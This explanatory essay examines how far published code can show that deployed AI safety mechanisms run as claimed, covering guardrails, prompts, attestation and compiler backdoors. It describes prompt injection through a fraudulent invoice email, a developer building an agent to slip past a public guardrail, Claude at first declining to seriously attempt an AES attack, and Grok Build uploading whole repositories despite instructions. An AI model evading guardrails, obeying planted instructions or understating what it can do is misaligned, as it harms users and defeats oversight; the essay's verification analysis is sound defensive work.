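# How far published source code can establish trust in deployed AI safety mechanisms

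## What has to be checked before published code can support a safety claim

AI developers often publish part of what they run, such as the code of a filter, the instructions a chatbot works under, or the model itself. One reason is to earn trust in their safety mechanisms, the parts of an AI system meant to prevent harm, by letting anyone inspect them instead of having to take the developer's word for it. This approach comes from open-source software, where programmers have long read and rebuilt one another's work, but it only partly carries over to AI. Most people use AI systems over a network, so they can read the code in a public repository, but the program that answers them runs on a computer they have no access to.

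Developers also differ a good deal in what they publish, and one may disclose some parts of a system but not others. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists which of seven developers had disclosed their system prompts, the standing text that an operator places before every conversation, as of July 2025. Anthropic had published the system prompts for its Claude web and mobile apps, but not those for its programming interface or the descriptions of the tools available to the model. xAI had published the prompts for its chatbot Grok. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had released the weights of their leading models, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, but no prompts for their own hosted services. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed no system prompts for their leading models.

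### The parts of a deployed system

A model's weights do nothing until other software sends them a request. The deployed system, meaning the exact configuration that answers users, has at least the following parts, any of which can contain a safety mechanism.

| Part | What it is | Safety mechanisms that live there |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour | Trained refusals of harmful requests |
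| System prompt | Standing instructions ahead of every conversation | Written rules, such as topics to avoid |
| Guardrail | A mechanism outside the model that checks or blocks its inputs, outputs or tool calls | Content filters, limits on particular actions |
| Harness | The ordinary program that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and permissions | Restricted permissions, steps that need human approval |
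| Inference stack | The software and hardware that turn weights and a request into an answer | Routing that sends each request to the right model and through the filters |
| Hardware | The machines at the bottom of the inference stack | Isolation that stops other programs, or even the machine's operator, from altering the code |

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) uses the weights to distinguish a model from a system. A stored system prompt can be a core component of the system, but it isn't part of the model because it contains no learned parameters. By that definition, a company that has "released the model" has released what is listed in the top row of the table.

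The rows also differ in how much a reader can learn from them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) separates symbolic artifacts from trained ones. People write symbolic artifacts, such as prompt templates, scripts and configuration files, and a reader can infer what they do from their contents. Weights are trained, and nobody can infer their behaviour from inspection alone. This difference affects what a developer can guarantee. Training a model to behave safely makes a bad action less likely but, as *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out, cannot guarantee that an agent will never break a given rule. A rule in ordinary code outside the model can guarantee this for the actions it covers, provided that the code runs.

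The parts also interact. A guardrail can block an answer, rewrite it or make the model try again, so the system people use may behave quite differently from the bare model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators test the intended model, prompt and scaffold (roughly, the harness) together.

The checks should cover the inference stack, which a safety claim can easily leave out, because faults there can affect a model's answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes how such faults intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. Even a new driver for the graphics processors can change a model's numerical results. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that companies use in production, and counted 11,508 packages and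 about 392 million lines of code beneath it. That stack is a composite that covers training as well as serving, and may not match any single company's system. Still, the repository a developer publishes as its "safety code" will usually contain only a small part of the software that runs.

### Source, program, hash and signature

Programmers write source code, and for many languages a program called a compiler translates it into a file of machine instructions, the compiled program. People with some training can read source code, but reading machine instructions is slow specialist work, and the compiled file contains no reliable record of the source it came from. A tampered compiler can also add behaviour that is not in the source. Much AI software is written in Python, which needs no separate compiling step, but companies usually ship it inside a container image, a package that bundles the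 code with all the libraries it needs. A reviewer then has to check that the image contains the published code and nothing that changes its effect.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in a long file flips about half of those bits. Two different files could share a hash, but finding such a pair by trial would take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, so in practice comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical. It doesn't show where a file came from or whether it is safe.

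A digital signature ties a file's hash to a person or organisation. The signer computes the signature from the hash and a secret key, and anybody with the matching public key can check that it fits the file. A valid signature shows that a holder of the secret key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the holder read them. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency to get into the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models, and published a release that stole users' cloud credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that a pipeline compromised in this way can still issue valid signatures, because the legitimate build system produced the file.

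### What a reader of the repository knows

Suppose a company sells a hosted agent that reads invoices from a customer's mailbox and pays them from the customer's bank account. A fraudster could email a false invoice, perhaps with hidden text telling the agent to send money to a new account. So the company puts a guardrail with two parts between the agent and the bank. A rule blocks any payment to an account that isn't on the customer's approved list, and holds any payment above a set limit until a person approves it. A small classifier model scans each email for planted instructions.

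The company publishes the guardrail's code and says on its website that every payment passes through it. It keeps the harness and the system prompt private, as trade secrets, and says that the agent runs on a well-known model whose weights anyone can download. The arrangement is realistic. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies the same combination of a private agent and a public guardrail, and starts from the fact that users cannot tell whether the guardrail runs at all.

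A careful customer can learn from the repository what the rule would do to a payment if the code ran as written. She can run the code on her own laptop, give it a payment of $9,000 to an unknown account, and watch it block the payment. She can also see whether a payment waits or goes through when the classifier crashes, and when the published code last changed.

Someone reading a company's published code for a payment agent does not know whether the company's servers run that version of the code, or any version of it. The approval limit in the repository may be $1,000, but a private configuration file could set a different one. The harness might contain a second route to the bank that skips the guardrail, such as a tool for retrying failed payments. The repository may include the code that loads the classifier but not the classifier's weights, and even with the weights, the reader could not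 tell by inspecting them what the classifier will miss. The reader has only the company's word for which model drives the agent. Any of this may also change from one payment to the next.

### Five questions

Her uncertainty comes down to five questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Does the published code do what the company claims? She can make real progress on this by reading and testing.
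2. Did the company build the running program from that code? Reading cannot answer this, however carefully she reads.
3. Are the weights what the company says they are? This applies to the agent's model and to the guardrail's classifier.
4. Is this system, unaltered, answering my request? A company may run the right program on most of its servers, or may have run it only until yesterday.
5. Does the mechanism prevent the harm? A guardrail can run exactly as published and still let a fraudulent invoice through.

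The system prompts published for the Grok chatbot appear to have omitted an instruction that the deployed system used. xAI began publishing the prompts after an incident in May 2025, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations and the company blamed an employee's unauthorised change. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to an upstream code path had pulled in deprecated instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. One of the lines xAI blamed was an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The programmer and blogger Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was absent from the history of the published prompts.

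Both accounts can be true. Old instructions remained outside the published files, and a change elsewhere brought them back into use. Someone who studied the repository that day would have seen only some of the instructions Grok was following. Willison proposed that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt, since copying by hand was plainly not working. That would narrow the gap between the published and deployed prompts, but readers would still be relying on xAI's automation to copy everything.

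*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders can check that the system answering a request is the one described in the company's documents. It covered nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but an outsider could not confirm at any of them that the system answering a request was the one that produced those results. The survey used only public documents and ordinary access, which are all a customer has, so it does not show what the companies verify internally.

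### Updates, negligence and deceit

A running safety mechanism can differ from the published one for three distinct reasons, and a check's value depends on which of them it can catch.

Developers routinely change prompts, filters and settings, often under an unchanged model name. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives an unusually full account of three such changes to its coding agent in the spring of 2026. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers, and a later test found a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic confirmed that its programming interface and inference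 layer were unaffected. Checking the model's weights every day would not have revealed any of these changes. They harmed quality, and Anthropic reports no effect on safety, but a change to a refusal rule could be introduced the same way.

Negligence means that the developer believes a mechanism is working when it is not. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a serious case from Anthropic's own risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with models to provide feedback. A flag intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging for about 50,000 people. Anthropic later used a model to review the transcripts, flagged 1,197 as high risk, and traced all but 62 of these to its own teams or to deliberate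 attack exercises. The known damage looks small relative to the length of the gap, but a verifier, meaning anyone who has to check a safety claim, should worry that one setting kept existing classifiers from running for eleven months.

Microsoft had a smaller failure of the same sort. Customers could set a policy to stop its Copilot assistant from using emails labelled confidential. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that a code error let Copilot use such emails if they were in the Sent Items or Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected.

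The remaining reason is deceit, where a company advertises a guardrail and knowingly runs something else. Nothing in the Grok, Claude or Copilot cases suggests that a company did this. The possibility still matters because checks that work well on honest companies tend to fail against deliberate deception.

The invoice company's customer could follow its changelog, the public list of its changes. This is a reasonable check on routine updates by an honest company, but it does not reveal gaps left by negligence, because a company cannot announce a gap it has not noticed.

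She could ask the company to compute the hash of the program on its servers and compare it with the hash of the published release. This would show whether an engineer had installed the wrong version by mistake. It would miss a flag like the one at Anthropic if the flag is set outside the program file, because the file's hash would still match. A dishonest company could also pass easily, because anyone can compute the hash of the published release and the company could send back that value.

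She could send the agent a false invoice and see whether the guardrail blocks it. This is better because it tests behaviour without relying on what the company says. But a test covers only the route it takes. Someone probing Claude through its public app would have learned nothing about the contractors' platforms, and a Microsoft customer who tried the policy on a message in the inbox would have seen it work. A dishonest company could also recognise the test account and switch the guardrail on for it.

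Stronger evidence can come from remote attestation, in which protected hardware signs a statement identifying the code it has loaded. This can expose both a careless company and one that lies about which guardrail it runs, but it does not answer the fifth question. Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer can study the public guardrail and build an agent that gets past it, and that proof of a guardrail's execution should not be advertised as proof of safety. In the invoice case, the developer might need only one line in the private system prompt, telling the agent to add each new payee to the approved list before paying. If the guardrail does not protect that list, it would run exactly as published on every payment and still approve fraudulent ones below the limit.

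## Reading the published code: what inspection can and cannot show

The invoice company's customer can read the published guardrail herself, but she gains more if many capable strangers read it too. In July 2026 NVIDIA, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and dozens of other organisations founded the Open Secure AI Alliance on that idea, to develop shared, open tools for protecting software and AI agents. The Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that open source earned its role in the economy "not by being free, but by being observable". Anyone can look for faults in an open system, test a repair, and run the result on their own machines. The Alliance wants models, harnesses and guardrails all to be open in this way.

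NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* describes a recent intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Closed AI tools blocked the forensic work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers, and used it to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. This is good evidence for the value of being able to run a model yourself, but weaker evidence for the value of reading code, because Hugging Face did not have to inspect how the model worked.

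The case for reading published code comes from an older tradition in computer security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains its design. They accept that hiding a well-built system can slow an attacker down, but they object to relying on it, because hiding a flaw does not remove it and leaves fewer people able to report it. Members of the Alliance do not claim that publication is enough. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) says that "openness alone does not guarantee trust" and also asks for testing, safeguards and human oversight.

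*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that when computers make official decisions, such as which taxpayers to audit, disclosing the source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that the process is fair. Most citizens cannot read code, and experts who can read it often fail to predict what it will do. A machine learning system derives its decision rule from data, so the source code shows how it learned the rule but not the rule itself. Even someone who fully understands a disclosed rule may still wonder whether officials used it in her case.

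They argue that disclosure is often unnecessary because cryptography can partly replace it. An agency can publish a commitment, a short value that fixes its rule in advance without revealing it. Later it can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces an outsider that the committed rule produced a particular decision while keeping the rule secret. Their main example is the US diversity visa lottery. Publishing the lottery's code would not show that officials ran the draw only once, since they could rerun it until they liked the winners. Committing to the rule in advance and taking the random numbers out of the officials' control would solve this problem.

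The argument works for what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that everybody faced the same rule. They state that a consistent rule can still be a bad one, and publishing a rule lets the most people judge whether it works. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) raised the related objection that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie outside the code.

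Kroll and colleagues also defend some secrecy, because tax cheats who know which signs trigger an audit will avoid them and keep cheating. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn that decision-makers can use such worries, and appeals to trade secrets, to hide their own interests. One way to test a company's claim that it needs secrecy is to ask how its mechanism works. A fraudster who reads the approved-account rule learns that he needs an approved account, which he still doesn't have. If he obtains the email classifier, he can rewrite his message on his own computer until the classifier passes it. Secrecy therefore adds little protection to the account rule but may add some to the classifier.

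### Fixed rules and learned judgments

Grok Build, a coding agent from xAI, has safety mechanisms of both kinds. It edits files and executes commands on the user's computer. xAI (which now also uses the name SpaceXAI) published the source of its harness in July 2026. xAI's *Permissions* (2026) describes rules that let a user allow every command that begins with `git` and deny `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders. A deny rule always overrides an allow rule. Ordinary code enforces this order, so a reader can confirm it in the source and write tests for it. She can also see that `find . -delete`, which erases files too, does not match the `rm -rf` rule. To limit that damage, she would need the sandbox, a separate mechanism that restricts what an approved command can do to files and the network.

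Grok Build also has an Auto mode, in which a classifier approves the tool calls it labels safe. The source can show which calls go to the classifier and whether deny rules still apply afterwards, as xAI promises, but not which calls a learned classifier will approve.

For fixed rules, a reader can sometimes prove how the code behaves for every input. Tests alone cover only the inputs somebody tried, but Kroll and colleagues describe how reading the code can extend their coverage. The reader finds the points where the program branches, sorts the possible inputs into classes that the program treats alike, and tests one input from each class. The invoice guardrail's payment rule checks whether the account is on the list and whether the amount exceeds the limit, which gives four classes. If the reader confirms that nothing else affects the outcome, four tests cover every possible payment. Computer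 scientists call a fact that holds for every input an invariant, and software verification means proving invariants mathematically.

Rice's theorem limits how far anyone can automate code inspection. It states that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it would ever pay an unapproved account. If a checker could do this, a programmer could use it to find out whether any program P finishes, by writing a new program that first runs P with all access to the bank removed and then pays an unapproved account. The new program makes that payment only if P finishes. But Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it finishes.

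The theorem rules out a single method that works on every program. It still allows a checker that is sometimes inconclusive, or a proof about one program, especially if its programmers kept it simple to make the proof easier. A payment rule with two comparisons and no loops is about as easy to verify as a program can be. Aircraft makers already verify much harder software, although Kroll and colleagues describe complete verification of a program as expensive specialist work. Some programming languages also prevent whole classes of mistakes.

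A proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, such as "No payment goes to an account outside this fixed list." "This email contains no planted instructions" is too vague to prove, because people can phrase an instruction in endless ways and no definition covers them all. The invoice company could prove that a payment waits whenever the classifier flags an email or crashes, but not that the classifier flags the right emails. Reading more source code would not help, although interpretability researchers try to recover a classifier's rules from its weights. Cofone and Strandburg argue that inscrutable algorithms still allow some forms of disclosure. For the classifier, these might include the score at which it flags an email and the company's own test results.

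### What the source fixes and what the program fetches

An outsider found a serious problem in Grok Build before its source was public. For *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab (2026) used a proxy to record everything version 0.2.93 sent. cereblab planted a file containing a unique marker in a code repository, then told the agent to reply "OK" and open no files. Grok Build uploaded the whole repository anyway, including its history, and cereblab recovered the marker from the captured upload. In another run, on a 12 GB repository of random files, the requests to the model totaled 192 KB, while a separate storage channel carried 5.10 GiB before cereblab stopped recording. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads. The captures prove that the files left the machine and that xAI's servers accepted them, but not that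 xAI trained on them.

On July 13 the uploads stopped, though the program on the researcher's machine had not changed. The Hacker News (2026) reported that xAI's server had begun sending a different setting, `disable_codebase_upload: true`. Two days later xAI published the source code.

The episode supports both parts of Kroll and colleagues' argument. The researcher did not need the source code to catch the behaviour. Someone with the source code of version 0.2.93 could have found the upload code and the setting that controlled it, but not the value xAI's server was sending that day.

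The published source separates into parts that the code settles and parts that the program picks up elsewhere.

| Part of Grok Build | Where it comes from | What a reader of the source can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Order of permission rules | The published code | Whether a deny rule beats an allow rule |
| The rules themselves | Files on the user's machine or in the project | How the program will apply them |
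| Main system prompt | A template in the published code | The standing text, but not everything added to it |
| Model | xAI's servers, unless the user chooses another provider | Where the program sends its requests |
| Feature switches | Partly xAI's servers | What each switch turns on or off |
| Plug-ins and outside tools | Marketplaces, projects and remote servers | How the program loads and calls them |
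| Extra instructions | Files in the project folder | Which filenames the program looks for |

Several of these can change the agent's behaviour without any change to its source. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks xAI's documentation, records that Grok Build automatically reads instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` from the project folder, as well as plug-ins and instructions written for a rival agent, Claude Code. According to xAI's *Settings*, a project's configuration file can supply tool servers, plug-ins and permission rules, so whoever writes the project may influence what the agent is allowed to do. A project file cannot control some settings, such as the default permission mode, and a reader can check that the code enforces this.

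Users can also reduce how much they must take on trust. xAI's *Enterprise Deployments* describes a file in which an administrator can pin settings so that neither the user nor xAI's remote settings can override them. The lock that stops users from automatically approving every action takes effect only when it is set in files that the machine's administrator controls. A company could pin its settings, build the agent from source and point it at a model on its own servers. The Alliance's case is strongest here because the people who read the code also run it.

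Most users will do less than that, and it is less clear what they can learn from the repository. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, counted 844,530 lines of Rust code, released in a single commit, so readers cannot see how the program developed. He found remnants of the upload code that seemed to be disabled, including a function that now only returns an error. However, The Hacker News cites a separate analysis of build 0.2.99 that found upload code still in the compiled program, disabled only by a server setting. The two findings may concern different versions or different functions. A user who installed the precompiled program cannot tell from the repository which finding describes her copy.

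According to the introductory file in SpaceXAI's *Grok Build*, the company periodically copies the code from an internal repository and records which version it copied. The company does not accept outside contributions. A reader who fixes a fault can therefore use the fix in her own copy and report the problem, but other users have to wait for the company to release a fix.

### Partial releases: Grok's prompts and X's feed

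xAI's earlier release of Grok's system prompts, which began in May 2025, covered much less of the running system. SpaceXAI describes the repository on GitHub as holding prompts for the Grok chat assistant and for the bot that answers on X. GitHub gives its main language as Jinja, which is used for templates: another program fills in the gaps and can include or skip whole passages each time it assembles a prompt. To know what Grok received, a reader would need the values that went into the gaps and the code that put them there, as well as the template. The instructions that resurfaced in July 2025 came in through just such an upstream code path.

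An outsider could ask the chatbot to repeat its instructions and compare the answer with the repository. This is a weak check, because a model may refuse, omit parts or make them up. Willison found that Grok 4 Heavy would not reveal its prompt at all. A match would be mildly reassuring, but any differences might only be the model's errors in repeating the text.

The social network X has published the code behind its "For You" feed, which decides how far a post spreads. On January 10, 2026, its owner, Elon Musk, promised to release all the code that determines which posts the feed recommends, and to repeat the release every four weeks with notes for developers. PPC Land (2026) reported that the code appeared about ten days later, and Glitchwire reported that Musk announced a newer version on May 15. But heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains that X published the architecture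 and logic without the weighting factors or the internal parameters of Phoenix, the model that makes the predictions.

These missing numbers decide what the feed does. In outline, the model estimates the probability *p* of each thing a user might do with a post, such as replying to it or blocking its author, and the program combines the estimates into a score:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + …

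Each *w* is a weighting factor. Suppose, using invented figures, that a post has a 10% chance of a reply and a 1% chance of a block, and that a reply counts for 1 point. If a block counts for −5, the post scores 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. If a block counts for −20, it scores 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 and falls below a post that nobody reacts to. The published code would be the same in both cases, so a reader can tell that blocks count against a post but not whether they count enough to stop an abusive post from spreading.

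Without the weighting factors and the model's parameters, outsiders can't recompute a post's score, so they can't check the code against a live feed. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) did not think the release offered transparency that would help anyone understand how X works.

X was in some ways more open in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. Its release that year included a table of weighting factors, which the Knight First Amendment Institute analysed. The institute noted that platforms often adjust these factors and that the table would stay useful only if Twitter kept it current. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, found that the model's weights and other key details were missing then too.

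### Whether anyone finds the faults

Publishing code gives people the chance to find faults, but they may not take it. The standard example is the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Because the programmer had left out a length check, one computer could send another a short message, claim that it was much longer, and get back whatever lay next to it in the other machine's memory, possibly including passwords or keys. Kroll and colleagues point out that this was a common kind of error, that the code had passed an open-source review, and that the bug then went unnoticed for two years while anyone was free to read the code. The best commercial tools for finding this class of error also missed it, because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they were designed to detect.

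Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix what they find. That did not happen in time with Heartbleed. They also cite an argument that the many who benefit from open code have little incentive to pay for its upkeep. A guardrail from a small invoice company would probably attract far fewer readers than OpenSSL did.

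HAWK, a digital signature method intended to resist future quantum computers, had received about as much expert attention as a new design is likely to get. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental. Its designers, who include researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI, had entered it in a public competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, where specialists are supposed to attack every entry. It survived two rounds of review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) then reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

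HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently. Nobody had established whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice until Mythos found such a symmetry. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. No deployed system used HAWK, and its larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

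HAWK's open design let an outsider find the weakness before anyone depended on it, which is a success for publication. It is also a reason to be careful about how much a clean record proves. Cryptography Engineering (2026) notes that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that specialists already knew. Two years of expert review had not exhausted those tools, even though HAWK is a compact mathematical design, while Grok Build has more than 800,000 lines of code.

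### What AI reviewers change

AI makes it much easier to read code at that scale. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software its researchers pointed it at, including several major cryptographic libraries. Publicly available models also help with ordinary reading. Willison used Claude Code to download and explore the Grok Build repository within hours of its release, and found the prompts and the old upload code. But he was not confident that he understood when the agent switches between the sets of tools copied from its rivals.

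The invoice company's customer could ask a model to review the guardrail, but she should be cautious if it finds nothing, because that result may depend more on the model's instructions and effort than on the code. Anthropic's other main result in the same work was an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first Claude would not seriously try, and reported that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. After a researcher told it to look for new ideas, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

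Reports of problems need checking too. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm, because anyone can run the program against a weakened test version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the key. The AES attack is far too slow to run, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the method, which the model had found in a week. Cryptography Engineering warns that models are still better at producing results that look real than results that are real. Most guardrail faults are easy to confirm. A reviewer that claims the payment rule has a hole can supply a payment that gets through, and the customer can try it on her laptop.

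Attackers can run the same models on the same code, but a company can have its code reviewed and repaired before publishing it. After publication the attacker has the easier task, because he needs only one flaw that works, while the defender has to confirm and fix them all. Anthropic says models already find bugs faster than people can sort, verify and repair them. Attackers can also learn from a published repair where the flaw was, which endangers anyone who has not yet updated. The invoice company could update all its servers at once, but the maker of a downloaded agent has to wait for its users to install the update.

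Keeping the source private would not remove this danger. cereblab had only the compiled version of Grok Build, but still extracted the names of its internal source files and of the storage area that received the uploads. Hiding the code slows an attacker somewhat, but it can hinder honest reviewers more, because they are less likely to put in the effort.

Deliberate deception is harder for any reviewer to detect than an honest mistake. Kroll and colleagues mention the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write programs that miscount votes or skim money while looking innocent to other programmers. AI reviewers may become good at catching such tricks, but they can examine only the files they receive. The people behind the xz backdoor kept a crucial piece of it out of the public repository.

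## Checking that a program was built from its published source

A customer who has reviewed published source code can check that the company's program was built from it by compiling the same files and comparing the hash of her result with the hash of the company's program. If the hashes match, the company's program is identical to what her tools produce from that source.

An outsider can compile the published source and compare the hash of the result with that of the company's program, but this check can mislead in two ways. The outsider's compiler may add something that no source file contains, and if the company used the same compiler, the hashes will match anyway. Honest builds of the same source also often differ for harmless reasons, such as a date stored in the file, so a mismatch may not be a sign of tampering. Both problems also affect AI software written in Python, because the Python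 interpreter is normally built with a C compiler.

### A backdoor that no source file contains

Paul Karger and Roger Schell described the compiler problem in 1974, when they reviewed the security of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. An attacker's change to a compiled program disappears when somebody recompiles the program from clean source. Karger and Schell saw that the attacker could avoid this by altering the compiler to add a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present) to the programs it compiles. The Multics compiler for the language PL/I was itself a PL/I program, so each version compiled the next, and an altered version could pass the backdoor on. They called such backdoors "quite practical to implement" (quoted in Wheeler, 2009, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*).

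Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, built a compiler that inserts a backdoor into programs it compiles, after reading about the idea in an Air Force security review. His Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), explains in three steps how he built it.

1. Write a program that prints its own source code. It stores its text as data and prints that text twice, once as code and once as the stored data. Such a program can carry any amount of other code along with it.
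2. Notice that a compiler can hold information that its source lacks. Thompson's example is `\v`, which stands for the vertical tab, character number 11. A programmer who adds `\v` to a C compiler written in C must at first write the number 11 in its source. Once he has installed the new compiler, he can replace the 11 with `\v`, because the installed compiler already turns `\v` into 11. From then on each version gets the number from the version before it, and no source file contains it.
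3. Hide a backdoor in the same way. Thompson added code to the compiler's source that recognised two programs. When the compiler translated `login`, the program that checks passwords, the added code made it accept an extra password that Thompson had chosen. When the compiler translated its own source, the added code inserted itself again, using the self-printing trick. Thompson compiled this source once, installed the result and put the clean source back.

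Anyone who later compiled the compiler's clean source with the installed compiler got another altered compiler. Reading the source of `login` and of the compiler would not have revealed the tampering.

Cox (2023), in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, obtained the original backdoor code from Thompson and ran it on a simulator of 1970s Unix. The backdoor takes 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. A clean compiler turned the clean compiler source into a program of 10,724 bytes, while the altered compiler turned the same source into one of 12,918 bytes containing the backdoor. After rebuilding both the compiler and `login` from clean source, Cox could still log in as the administrator with the password "codenih". He also wrote a version for the modern language Go, and that backdoor also survived after he removed it from the source.

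Thompson once tried the backdoor on colleagues by letting another group at Bell Labs copy the altered compiler. According to Cox, the group noticed that something was wrong because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself. They eventually stopped the backdoor from reproducing, though by Thompson's account they never found out what it was. The backdoor was also fragile. It recognised `login` by one exact line of text, so a programmer who rewrote that line would have disabled it without knowing. Wheeler warns defenders not to count on this fragility, because an attacker can include many triggers, and if some fail, the others may let him back in to add new ones.

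Attackers have tampered with real programming tools in simpler ways. In *Ken Thompson*, the blogger jpluimers (2016) describes a 2009 virus that replaced a library file in a developer's copy of Delphi, a programming tool, so that every program the developer compiled afterwards carried the virus. In the XcodeGhost attack of 2015, someone put altered copies of Xcode, Apple's software for building iPhone apps, on Chinese file-sharing sites. Developers who found Apple's own download slow used these copies, so WeChat and many other apps entered the App Store with added code that sent details of the user's device to the attacker's server.

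In the XcodeGhost case, the app developers' source code was clean, so reading it would not have revealed the problem. But the altered Xcode did not reproduce itself in new compilers, so a developer could fix the problem by installing a genuine copy and rebuilding the app. With Thompson's compiler, that fix could fail because every available copy might descend from an altered one.

### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

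Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Hardly anyone could follow that advice, and for about twenty years there seemed to be no other defence against the attack. Schneier (2006), in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, called an early paper by Wheeler interesting because everybody thought no defence existed. The paper developed an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in a few sentences in 1998, and Wheeler later supplied a formal proof. The method, diverse double-compiling, needs a second compiler that is unlikely to contain the same backdoor.

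Call the suspect compiler A, its published source S, and the independent compiler T. In the simplest case, where the supplier used S to build both A and the compiler that produced A, the method works like this:

1. Compile S with T, and call the result B.
2. Compile S with B, and call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If c(S, T) is the program that compiler T produces from source S, then C = c(S, c(S, T)). If the supplier built A with an older version of the compiler, step 1 uses that version's source instead of S.

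Comparing B with A would be pointless, because different compilers produce different machine instructions from the same source. In Wheeler's example, two good compilers turn a program that prints the result of 2 + 2 into different files, but both files print 4 when run. Likewise, B and A are different files, but they do the same thing if both follow S. Because they are compilers, this means B should turn S into exactly the same bytes as an untampered A would.

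The sizes from Cox's demonstration show how this would expose Thompson's backdoor. Suppose a customer had the altered compiler, the clean source, and an independent compiler that could compile that source.

| Step | Compiler used | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rebuild | Suspect compiler A | Clean source S | 12,918 bytes, identical to A |
| First compilation | Independent compiler T | S | B, whose size depends on T |
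| Second compilation | B | S | C, 10,724 bytes |
| Comparison | None | None | C does not match A |

Rebuilding a backdoored compiler with itself doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the compiler inserts it again and produces an identical copy. Suppose a different compiler, T, compiles the published source to produce compiler B. T doesn't insert the backdoor, so B doesn't contain it, and neither does C, the compiler that B then builds from the same source.

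Wheeler tried the method on two small Lisp compilers, one clean and one malicious, that another researcher had written to demonstrate the attack. Only the clean one matched. The differing bytes in the malicious one showed code that looked for a login program, which a legitimate compiler has no need to do.

The method rests on several assumptions:

- T has no hidden code that affects the compilation of S. It may be slow, or even malicious in other respects.
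- T gives the language in S the same meaning that S relies on, including any non-standard extensions.
- The compiler that S describes is deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.
- The verifier can trust the machines, the comparison program, and her copies of A and S.

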